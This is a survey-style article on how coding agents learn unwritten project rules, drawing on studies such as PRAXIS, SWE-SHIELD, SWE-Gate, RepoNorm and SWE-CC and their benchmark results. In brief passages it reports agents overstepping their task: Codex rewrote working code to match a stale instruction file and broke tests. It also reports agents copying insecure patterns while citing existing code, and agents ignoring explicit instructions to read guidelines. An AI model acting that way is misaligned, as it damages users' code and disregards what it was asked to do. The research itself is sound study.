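| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 (26.0%) | 46 (35.1%) |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 34 (26.0%) | 36 (27.5%) |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 21 (16.0%) | 56 (42.7%) |

The gain ranges from two tasks to 35, so an average would not mean much. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 benefits most because it is strong in general but had less training on these subjects. Oddly, though, it started below the two other models. Some of its early failures may have come from a poor fit with OpenHands. If so, the gain overstates how much it learned about the projects.

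The 42.7% result also comes from the newest model, GPT-5.5 (April 2026). KoCo-Bench reports 34.2% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no practice, but that average gives four subject areas equal weight, although one has only eight tasks. Weighted by task, as in the table, the result is about 28%. On AInsteinBench, a set of bugs in scientific software, PRAXIS raised the share of bugs that OpenHands fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%.

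Jiang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, which researchers call an ablation:

- The agent solved 36 tasks when a model extracted the knowledge by reading the source code, without practice.
- It solved 37 when the units stayed with their original function and the system neither copied nor merged them.
- It also solved 37 when the system chose units by their similarity to the task, not by the code the agent was touching.
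- It solved 38 when the units were plain text without the four fields.

Every part seems to help, but the four variants are within two tasks of each other, so their ranking means little. The paper's significance test covers the average share of tests passed per task, not the number of tasks solved. Surprisingly, practice on a single function was enough to beat Trace2Skill, a competing system that solved 33 tasks. One function can hardly reveal most of a project's contracts, so part of the gain may come from more general hints about the project.

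To see what the agent had learned, two engineers sorted 75 randomly chosen units.

| Kind of knowledge | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 34.7% | How the project computes a reward, or limits on an algorithm |
| API patterns | 24.0% | How to use the project's functions |
| Interface contracts | 22.7% | Unstated expectations about the type and shape of inputs and results |
| Error handling | 14.7% | Which errors to pass on and which default to return |
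| Other | 4.0% | Matters of style |

The engineers rated the units 4.28 out of 5 on average for truthfulness, but only 3.62 for how well they could trace the evidence. The researchers also inspected 50 tasks and found that the units contributed meaningfully in 36 of them. The agent solved less than half that share of tasks, so knowing a relevant rule was often not enough to solve the task.

### Practice on past changes

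PRAXIS compares only what functions do when they run, so it doesn't detect when an agent's version duplicates a helper function or bypasses a module but produces the same outputs. This makes it better suited to contracts than to rules about structure.

In *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 24 past changes to a company's internal project without seeing the solutions. It then compared each attempt with the change that the experts had accepted and noted what it should have done differently. On seven later tasks, which are too few to settle much, the notes helped it choose the right files. In the best of four set-ups, the overlap with the files that the experts had edited rose from 61% to 80%. Two language models acting as judges preferred the solutions written with notes in 26% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the set-up and the judge.

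Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026), in *Skill Issue*, removed past changes from the current versions of three projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make them again. An optimisation program then used these attempts to write a document of advice for each project. With advice from the better of two such programs, the agent solved 51 of 69 new tasks, compared with 43 without advice. Kozyrev and colleagues could not distinguish this gain from ordinary variation between runs.

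They then showed one project's documents to one of its maintainers, who found a lot of general advice that an agent should not need, but also real project knowledge. One document explained that adding a module means changing three files, which nobody had written down before. The maintainer called this explanation "great and important".

### Tacit, or only undocumented

Jiang and colleagues say that the missing knowledge exists only in developers' minds and is rarely in the documentation, comments or source code. But PRAXIS could learn only from the project itself. A person who read both sides of the search code and asked why each used the template could have worked out the rule. That makes the knowledge implicit in Shaw's terms and relational in Collins's. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) stretches the vocabulary further by classing what an agent learns from debugging as somatic, Collins's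 term for knowledge in the body.

The ablation without practice also counts against the stronger claim. Reading the source code, combined with the rest of the system, took the agent from 25 tasks to 36, and practice added only six more. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless take the ablation to confirm that direct analysis of source code cannot recover this knowledge. In the first experiment, the agent also wrote summaries from reading, but they helped very little. One difference is that PRAXIS filtered the knowledge and delivered it next to the relevant code, so how knowledge is delivered may matter as much as how it is discovered.

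In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), other researchers had agents put unwritten contracts into words. Their example is a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that they exist. The agent first proposes that the address must not be empty. A solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a rule, then finds a counterexample, and the agent refines the rule until it requires four readable bytes.

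If the knowledge is merely undocumented, a team can document it, and the units that PRAXIS produces could serve as a first draft. Someone would have to check them, because the method treats the original function as correct. If the original has a bug, the method treats the agent's correct version as the mistake, and the resulting lesson is to reproduce the bug. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) notes that a contract is valuable only if it captures what a function is meant to do, which may differ from what the code does. Agents can reproduce a project's flaws even without such lessons. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents copied insecure patterns from a project and cited the existing code as justification, although they could recognise vulnerabilities when reviewing code.

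Even a correct unit leaves out the reason for the rule, so developers still have to supply it. Some teams interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) configured their agents to pause when they found mid-task that they lacked necessary knowledge, so that a developer could find the colleague who had it.

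## Design rules stated only in code review

Many design rules first appear in writing when someone breaks them. A developer proposes a change, which GitHub calls a pull request, and a colleague comments on particular lines. If the change goes against something the colleague takes for granted, the comment may be the first place anyone has written the rule down.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library that checks and converts data. To make the library leave certain extra fields out of its output, a contributor introduced a new form of the schema that describes the data. The code worked, but a reviewer pointed out that the schema was a public interface, so changing it would break other people's programs. The reviewer suggested an extra parameter instead, and the contributor switched to that design. Some projects copy such rules into a contribution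 guide, but many rules stay in the review thread.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case in Django, a framework for building websites. Database queries were returning duplicate rows, and someone added a call to `distinct()` to remove them. The change passed all tests and was merged, but developers reverted it after finding that it did not work properly with the PostgreSQL database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that used `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the same problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed all the tests.

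### Mining the threads

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, to measure how often this happens. They started from two existing sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In each task, an agent gets a problem report (an issue) from a real project and writes a patch, which must pass tests. The accepted fixes average 13 changed lines in Verified and 198 in Pro.

A program called DesignHunter extracts rules from the projects' review threads. In the online shop, suppose a reviewer wrote "amounts are in cents here" about a change that stored 25.00. The program would work as follows:

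1. A language model reads the thread six comments at a time and extracts each design suggestion with its reason. It skips requests about procedure.
2. The program compares the lines under discussion with the final version of the change. If 25.00 has become 2500, a model judges that the author adopted the suggestion, and notes when it applies: whenever code stores an amount of money.
3. The program groups similar suggestions from different threads, and a model merges them into design constraints. Each constraint has a problem (which unit to use), one or more options, the conditions for each option, and code examples.

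The result resembles the old notations for design rationale, except that nobody has to fill it in. DesignHunter produced 10,885 constraints, and two experienced developers judged 90.4% of a sample of 374 to be valid. Yu and colleagues then matched issues to constraints that either came from the review of the change that fixed the issue or came from elsewhere in the project and resembled that fix in meaning. Human annotators kept 1,787 of the 2,458 matches, which cover 495 issues in six projects.

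Because of this matching, SWE-SHIELD largely tests whether an agent can anticipate a reviewer's objections. A constraint from the review of the fix was usually not in writing when the issue came up, and reviewers often stated it because the human author's first version broke it. The people who fixed these issues therefore often failed to anticipate the objections at the first attempt too, and there is no human baseline to show how much better they did than agents. Yu and colleagues also found that some accepted fixes violate relevant constraints.

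### Satisfied, violated or neutral

Three language models check each patch against each constraint, and the majority decides. They first determine whether the constraint applies to the patch, and then whether the patch follows it. A patch that stores a gift card's balance as 25.00 violates the constraint that amounts be stored in cents, and one that stores 2500 satisfies it. The constraint doesn't apply to a patch that only changes the colour of a button, so the verdict is neutral.

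Yu and colleagues compute three rates from these judgements, which add up to 100%:

- The design satisfaction rate is the share of issues where at least one constraint applies to the patch and the patch satisfies all that apply.
- The design violation rate is the share where the patch violates at least one applicable constraint.
- The design neutral rate is the share where no constraint applies.

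These rates are per issue, so a patch that follows three constraints and breaks one counts as a violation. A compliance rate per constraint would be higher.

At least two of the three judges agreed in 95% of cases, but three judges picking labels at random would do so 78% of the time. A more informative check compared the verdicts with human judgment. Two experts reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them. Because the experts disagreed with about one verdict in five, differences of a few points between agents mean little.

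| Tasks | Agent and model | Functional success | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral | Passed tests and satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% | 34.6% |
| Verified | Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 30.0% |
| Verified | Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
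| Pro | SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% | 13.8% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| Pro | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% | 4.7% |

The satisfied and violated figures for GPT-5 may be swapped, since the paper's breakdown by test result adds up to 41.1% satisfied.

On the Pro tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than three times as many issues as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its violation rate was only about three percentage points lower. For each agent, Yu and colleagues checked whether patches that pass the tests are more likely to satisfy the constraints. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. The highest value was 0.12, and none of the seven results was statistically significant. A strong relation would have shown up, but errors by the judges could hide a weak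 one.

At most 36% of Gemini 3 Pro's patches passed the tests but broke a rule, because only 36% of all its patches violated any rule. The 42-point difference in the table (77.0 minus 34.6), which can be read as that share from one of the paper's columns, must therefore include neutral patches.

### A lock that hides other errors

In another Django task, the agent's patch violated a constraint on `lock()`, a function that tries to lock a file so that two processes do not write to it at the same time. If another process already holds the lock, Python raises a `BlockingIOError`. The constraint requires `lock()` to catch only this error. The patch caught every `OSError`, a category that includes `BlockingIOError` and many other errors, such as the one raised when a disk doesn't support locks.

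With the agent's version, a program using such a disk would learn only that it did not get the lock. It might keep retrying, waiting for a nonexistent process to release it. With the accepted version, the program would receive the actual error. The constraint is meant to preserve backward compatibility, since programs that handle the other errors themselves would no longer see them under the agent's version. Both versions give the same result in a test where two processes compete for a file.

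Yu and colleagues did not sort the constraints into kinds, so SWE-SHIELD cannot show which kinds agents violate most. They say error handling, security checks and maintainability come up often, but give no counts. Of the 377 constraints that at least one of the four models violated on the Pro tasks, all four violated only 35. Most violations therefore do not come from a fixed set of rules that no model can follow.

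### Giving the constraints to the agent

Yu and colleagues then showed the agents the constraints for each issue and had them revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.9% to 35.3%. Functional success fell for every model except GPT-5, which improved slightly. In one case, the agent identified that it should reuse existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum, but used them only in some situations and otherwise used its own version.

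Some of the remaining violations are probably errors by the judges. But the experiment was easier for the agents than real work would be, because Yu and colleagues used the accepted fix to help select the relevant constraints. An agent starting on a new issue has no accepted fix and would have to find the three or four relevant constraints among thousands. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that revised their patches without seeing the constraints.

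### Review comments as tests

In SWE-Gate, He and colleagues replaced the judges with tests. They took rules from review comments and transferred each one to a suitable place in another Python project, where an agent inserted a bug. Each of the 303 tasks has a functional test for the bug and a separate test for the rule. Each task also includes one repair that passes only the functional test, which shows that the rule is an additional requirement, and one that passes both, which shows that the rule can be met.

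In one task, a program that exports tables silently accepts data types that the file format does not support. The functional test requires an error. The rule, which the agent sees in half of the experiment, requires the error message to name the unsupported type.

| Model | Rule withheld: fixed the bug | Of these, followed the rule | Rule given: fixed the bug | Of these, followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
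| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 125 (54.6%) | 227 | 160 (70.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 115 (54.2%) | 202 | 130 (64.4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 110 (50.7%) | 187 | 120 (64.2%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 10 (20.8%) | 28 | 13 (46.4%) |

The three stronger models followed the rule about half the time without seeing it. Stating the rule helped GPT-5.5, which completed 35 more tasks in full. GPT-5.4-mini's compliance rate rose by nearly as much, but that overstates its improvement. It fixed 30 fewer bugs and completed only ten more tasks in full, so many of the repairs that had broken the rule became failed repairs instead. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so a difference of ten tasks could be chance.

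Even with the rule in the prompt, 221 of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug broke the rule. GPT-5.5 did so in 29.5% of cases, which is surprising for a rule it had just read. The descriptions deliberately avoid naming an implementation, and some tests may require more than their description implies, although He and colleagues screened for this and inspected every task by hand.

SWE-Gate does sort its rules into kinds, which overlap. The table shows the compliance rate among successful repairs when the agent had the rule.

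| What the rule concerns | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering more than the reported case | 63.0% | 46.3% | 53.5% |
| Cleaning up resources such as open files | 62.5% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Encoding, escaping and quoting text | 68.3% | 51.1% | 55.9% |
| Data types, schemas and metadata | 68.3% | 60.7% | 64.1% |
| Raising the right error | 72.8% | 72.5% | 66.4% |
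| Compatibility with older code | 75.6% | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| Preserving order and arguments | 76.9% | 75.0% | 79.6% |
| Distinguishing a missing value from an empty one | 81.6% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

Some kinds of rules have few tasks, so their exact order is uncertain. But the agents did worst on rules that require them to look beyond the reported failure, and better on rules they can follow at the line they are editing.

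### What tests and judges overlook

For SWE-Gate, He and colleagues had to discard every review comment that no test could check, along with comments on naming, formatting and documentation, so its rules mostly concern behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that would be lost. The task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

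The gap between passing tests and meeting code review standards is large for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), every model would have passed 60–80% of the refactoring tasks if judged only by tests, but scored much lower on criteria that resemble a professional code review.

A model judge can recognise the problem with `LOG_WARNING()`, but it can overlook other problems. SWE-SHIELD's judges receive the issue, the constraint and the patch, but not the rest of the project, so they may miss that a new function duplicates an existing one. They also decide whether a constraint applies from what the agent changed, so if the agent fails to update a second file, a constraint about that file may count as neutral when it should count as violated.

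### Whether maintainers would merge the patch

The most direct way to grade a patch is to ask the people who would have to maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed the models' results relative to that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

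The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection, and not every rejected patch broke a design rule. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not really solve the problem or had bugs that the tests missed. "Breaks other code" can result from an unwritten contract, but also from carelessness. Design rules belong mostly under "code quality", which also covers wordy code and bad style. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

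METR notes that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after feedback, and that better prompts could probably solve many of the problems. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models can be compared on FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects write the tasks and the grading criteria. They use tests where possible and a language model to grade matters such as readability and design. Some criteria, including the rule about `LOG_WARNING()`, are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

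Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and puts more weight on requirements agents must infer. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent fixes both. Agents had the most trouble with this kind of rule in SWE-Gate. At its October 2026 launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported a new best score of 49.1% on November 9, for Claude Fable 5.2. The best model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.8%.

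A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the patches passed every blocker. The share is probably higher, because a patch can pass them all and still lose points for style. The standard may also be stricter than the projects' own, since the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks, partly because reviewers found edge cases that the merged change had missed. The score does not separate design from correctness, because either a bug or a broken design rule can reduce it to zero.

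## Conventions inferred from a repository and given to the agent

Reviewers rarely have to explain a convention that newcomers can copy from a neighbouring file, and coding agents copy existing code too. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four agents add a feature to a small web application for managing tasks and projects. In each trial, two ways of writing the code would pass the tests, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. When the application contained no comparable code, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the other option, they followed it, also in 359 of 360 runs.

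The agents copy mainly from the closest code, though. The new feature concerned tasks, and when the three existing files about tasks used one option and the three about projects used the other, the agents followed the task files in 694 of 720 runs. They had not always overlooked the project files. In 45 runs on the format of IDs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the task files every time even though it had project files with the other format in its context, and in 22 of those runs it discussed the conflict.

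In the online shop, an agent that puts the gift-card table next to the payment tables would therefore probably copy their use of whole cents, but it might not if it creates a separate module for gift cards. Some conventions don't show in the neighbouring code at all. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's conventions in advance and gives them to the agent in writing, and RepoNormBench, a benchmark to measure whether this helps.

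### Two patches that passed every test

Jinja is a Python library that fills templates, such as web pages, with data. Its `groupby` filter can, for example, group a list of customers by city. In one benchmark task, an agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash had to add a `case_sensitive` option to the filter, so that "Berlin" and "berlin" could count as the same city. The agent implemented the option, added tests and updated the filter's documentation, and its code passed all 171 functional checks. But the agent did not add an entry to `CHANGES.rst`, the list of changes that users consult before they upgrade.

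Jinja's contribution guide requires both this entry and a note in the function's documentation about the change, and the two requirements appear close together. The agent wrote the note but not the entry, so it may have copied the note from neighbouring functions without opening the guide. The omission matters to users because `groupby` now ignores case by default, which could alter existing pages without any error. Jinja's maintainers state the new default first in their entry for the real change.

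The other example comes from Tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens. Python text can contain surrogates, which are halves of characters from another text encoding. Tiktoken's core, written in Rust, rejects them. The existing `encode` function catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add an option to process text in overlapping chunks. The task description required it to keep the repair for text that is not chunked, and it did, but its new code for chunks called the Rust core directly, without the repair.

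All 18 functional checks passed, but text that Tiktoken normally accepts would cause an error once someone turned on chunking. The description mentioned only one of the two paths, which may have contributed to the mistake.

### From a pattern in the code to a rule

He and colleagues call a project's requirements, recommendations and settled practices its norms. They write a norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

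where r is the rule, s is its scope (the files it governs), c is the condition under which it applies, and e is any exception. Suppose a contribution guide contains the sentence "For new tests, use pytest." Then r is "use pytest", s is everything in the folder `tests/`, c is "when adding new tests", and e is empty. Without c, an agent might rewrite all the old tests. The scope can also be wider than the place where the evidence sits. In Tiktoken the evidence is in `encode`, but the norm governs any new code that passes text to the Rust core.

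RepoNorm extracts some norms from written sources, such as contribution guides and configuration files, and infers others from the code. The paper illustrates the inference with Jinja filters that receive an empty list:

1. A language model notices that `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. This value represents a missing result. The program that uses Jinja determines what happens next, for instance whether the page shows nothing or reports an error.
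2. The model proposes a hypothesis, that every filter which reduces a list to a single value does this.
3. RepoNorm lists all the functions in `filters.py`, and a model checks each of them, or a sample if there are too many. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the hypothesis. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty text.
4. The model narrows the rule to filters that select an element from the list. This excludes `sum` and `join`, which compute something new. RepoNorm then repeats the check.
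5. In a final review of the evidence, RepoNorm may search the project's history. It finds that Jinja's developers once moved another version of `first` into the same file and kept its behaviour for empty lists, which supports the rule. RepoNorm then accepts the norm. It could also have rejected it or held it back for a person to review.

An agent adding a filter for the longest text in a list would learn from this norm what to return for an empty list. The evidence is weaker than five filters would suggest, because `min` and `max` share code and RepoNorm does not count them as independent. Repeated narrowing could also make almost any hypothesis fit by excluding every counterexample, so RepoNorm strictly limits the number of revisions. Here the narrower scope makes sense, since an empty list has a sum but no first element. But the code can't show whether anyone decided on this norm, so RepoNorm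 labels such norms "observed" rather than "required" or "recommended".

The accepted norms go into text files, sorted by the part of the project they govern. The agent decides which files to read, whereas PRAXIS inserts its knowledge units into the agent's search results.

### Compliance in 121 tasks

RepoNormBench consists of 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. He et al. compiled 160 norms for these tasks, with help from language models but without looking at RepoNorm's output. About eight norms apply to the average task, and the task descriptions leave out roughly two thirds of them. Three small models each attempted every task three times: once with no added guidance, once with documentation generated by CodeWiki, and once with RepoNorm's norms.

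Automatic checks determine whether a patch satisfies each applicable norm. The norm compliance rate (NCR) is then an average over tasks:

NCR = (1/N) × Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

Pᵢ and Fᵢ are the numbers of norms that the patch for task i satisfies and violates, and N is the number of tasks whose patch satisfies or violates at least one norm. If one patch satisfies six of eight norms and another satisfies one of two, the NCR is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%, although the patches together satisfy seven of ten norms (70%).

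The benchmark separates two groups of norms. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes about changes, code style and type annotations. Behavioural norms cover what the program does, its interface, compatibility and dependencies.

| Model | Added guidance | Contribution norms | Behavioural norms | Norms absent from the task description | Passed all tests | Passed all tests and norms |
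|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 33.8% | 96.5% | 52.1% | 59.5% | 3.3% |
| | CodeWiki | 34.8% | 95.5% | 52.4% | 66.9% | 4.1% |
| | RepoNorm | 49.2% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 68.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | None | 32.2% | 94.8% | 50.1% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| | CodeWiki | 29.3% | 93.0% | 48.5% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| | RepoNorm | 43.4% | 93.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 25.3% | 87.6% | 43.4% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
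| | CodeWiki | 25.6% | 87.8% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 0.8% |
| | RepoNorm | 33.3% | 90.3% | 49.7% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

With RepoNorm, DeepSeek's compliance with contribution norms rose from 33.8% to 49.2%, and its compliance with norms absent from the task description rose from 52.1% to 61.3%. The gains on both measures are statistically reliable for all three models, but the calculation treats tasks from the same project as independent, which overstates the certainty. The checks for documentation norms are lenient, because they test only whether a patch changed the documentation, not whether the new text is correct, but the advantage remains when these checks are left out.

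DeepSeek's compliance with behavioural norms stayed near 96% throughout. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding, since agents can pick up many behavioural norms from the code they are editing. It also raises doubt about the value of RepoNorm's most elaborate part, the inference of norms from code. The biggest gains were in duties such as adding Jinja's changelog entry, which a contribution guide often states outright. The RepoNorm evaluation did not test the system's parts separately, so the inference may have added little.

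More tasks passed all their tests with RepoNorm (83 instead of 72 for DeepSeek), but none of these gains was statistically significant. The share of patches that passed all tests and satisfied every applicable norm never exceeded 8.3% (ten of 121). That standard is demanding because an agent with a 73% chance of satisfying each norm, DeepSeek's average with RepoNorm, would satisfy eight independent norms only about 8% of the time.

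### Describing a codebase and stating duties

*CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that documents how a codebase works. The system maps which parts of the code depend on which, divides them into modules, has agents document each module, and combines the results into overviews. The documentation includes architecture diagrams, interface descriptions and examples of use.

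CodeWiki seems to help agents write working code. DeepSeek solved 81 tasks with it, nearly as many as with RepoNorm, but its compliance with contribution norms barely changed, and Qwen's fell slightly. A page can describe `groupby` accurately without giving the agent a reason to open `CHANGES.rst`. A norm states what a contributor must do and when, so the agent doesn't have to infer its obligations from facts about the project.

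That is the explanation He and colleagues favour, and it is plausible, but the two resources also differ in arrangement and length. The experiment lacks a cheaper comparison, in which someone simply tells the agent to read the contribution guide first. That takes one sentence, while agents with RepoNorm used about a third more tokens than agents without guidance. (SWE-CC, a benchmark in the next section, tests whether agents look up contribution rules.)

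### When an inferred norm is wrong

GPT-6 Astra checked a sample of 300 of RepoNorm's accepted norms against the projects and judged 258 (86%) correct in every field. Two people rechecked part of the sample, and where they agreed with each other, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The average project has about 140 accepted norms, so at that rate about 20 of them would contain some error, though not always a harmful one.

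RepoNorm achieves this precision by leaving out doubtful candidates. Its accepted norms fully cover only 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly cover another 28. When an automated reviewer also admitted doubtful candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms, but the number of entries tripled and precision fell to 75%. He et al. did not test these larger collections on the coding tasks.

If RepoNorm had accepted its first hypothesis about Jinja, an agent adding a filter that multiplies numbers would have made it return the undefined value for an empty list, unlike `sum`. The agent might even have mistakenly changed `sum` to match.

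An agent may follow a wrong written convention even when the code contradicts it. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* describes trials in which the code demonstrated the better of two practices. Agents used the better practice in every decision when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and never when the standard required the worse practice. The 33% is far below the rate of imitation that Zhu and colleagues found, so agents evidently don't always follow the examples in the code.

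Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found a similar result in 40 small projects where the instruction file contradicted all the existing code. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

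A norm from RepoNorm, right or wrong, may carry less weight with an agent than the same sentence in an instruction file, because the agent opens RepoNorm's files with a tool. According to Xu and Wu, agents obey an instruction file over the code because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to give less weight. When Xu and Wu added an instruction to prefer the existing code, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices. He and colleagues did not compare norms in RepoNorm's files with the same norms in an instruction file.

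A correct norm can also become wrong when the project changes. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated paths and commands in real instruction files. Agents that tried to use them found nothing there, searched for the new location and fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the file. An outdated convention is harder to notice because code that follows it may still run.

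One safeguard is to check a norm against the code each time an agent uses it. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores facts about a repository with citations to the supporting code. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false facts whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code, and the agents caught them in every case. An overly broad norm would be harder to catch because its citations are genuine. For example, a norm generalized too far from Jinja's `first` and `random` could cite both accurately, since both do return the undefined value.

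A maintainer could probably recognise the overreach at once. RepoNorm has a web page where maintainers can see the evidence for doubtful norms and accept or reject them, but He and colleagues did not use this page in the coding experiments.

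## Contribution rules that agents do not look up or do not follow

A simpler alternative to RepoNorm is to tell the agent to read the project's contribution guide. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar approach with SWE-CC, a benchmark of 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects.

Its 500 tasks use the bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Besides fixing the bug, the agent has to add or update tests if behaviour changes, commit its work with a message, and write a pull request description. Many contribution rules concern these steps and would not apply if the agent submitted only a patch.

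### From a sentence to a checker

The documentation of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, contains the sentence "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". It refers to the message that describes a commit. Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 turn this sentence into a checker, a small program that decides whether an agent followed the rule:

1. The model reads the documentation and splits it into single obligations, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Here the condition is that the agent makes a commit, and the required behaviour is a first line of at most 71 characters.
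2. It keeps a rule only if a run leaves evidence about it, a contributor is responsible for it, and it is mandatory. Django has an almost identical limit of 72 characters, but the surrounding text allows exceptions, so the model classed that limit as a recommendation and left it out.
3. It writes the checker in two parts. One part selects every commit that the agent made, and the other measures the first line. A line of 41 characters passes and one of 93 fails. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply.
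4. It runs the checker on invented cases that follow the rule, break it, or fall outside it, and repairs the checker if a result is wrong.

A checker can test a length limit exactly by counting characters, but 64% of the checkers only approximate their rule. For example, Django requires commit messages in the past tense, so its checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of the agents' commits. Others are cruder. A checker for the plotting library Matplotlib detects code copied from elsewhere only if the agent puts it in a folder called `extern/`.

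Two engineers examined 150 of the checkers and accepted an estimated 87.2% as correct. Most of the faults were in the part that selects cases, which sometimes applied a rule too widely and so could report false violations. Dang and colleagues left the rejected checkers in the benchmark.

### Finding a rule and applying it

Four models, each in two harnesses, attempted every task in two settings. In one, the prompt gave a link to the project's guidelines and told the agent to fetch and read them before starting work. In the other, the prompt told the agent to read a local file containing the extracted rules. The table shows how often agents with the link looked for the rules, and the compliance rate in both settings.

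| Model | Harness | Tried to fetch a document | Retrieved rule text | Compliance with link | Compliance with local file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 13.2% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| | OpenHands | 75.6% | 43.2% | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 10.0% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 65.3% |
| | OpenHands | 2.8% | 1.0% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 34.8% | 10.6% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
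| | OpenHands | 51.0% | 31.6% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 3.6% | 0.2% | 55.9% | 56.9% |
| | OpenHands | 3.6% | 0.6% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Average | | 28.9% | 12.6% | 56.9% | 65.7% |

Despite the explicit instruction, agents tried to fetch a document in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved rule text in only 12.6%. More than half of the attempts failed, for example because the harness cut off long output or the agent could not handle special characters in the page.

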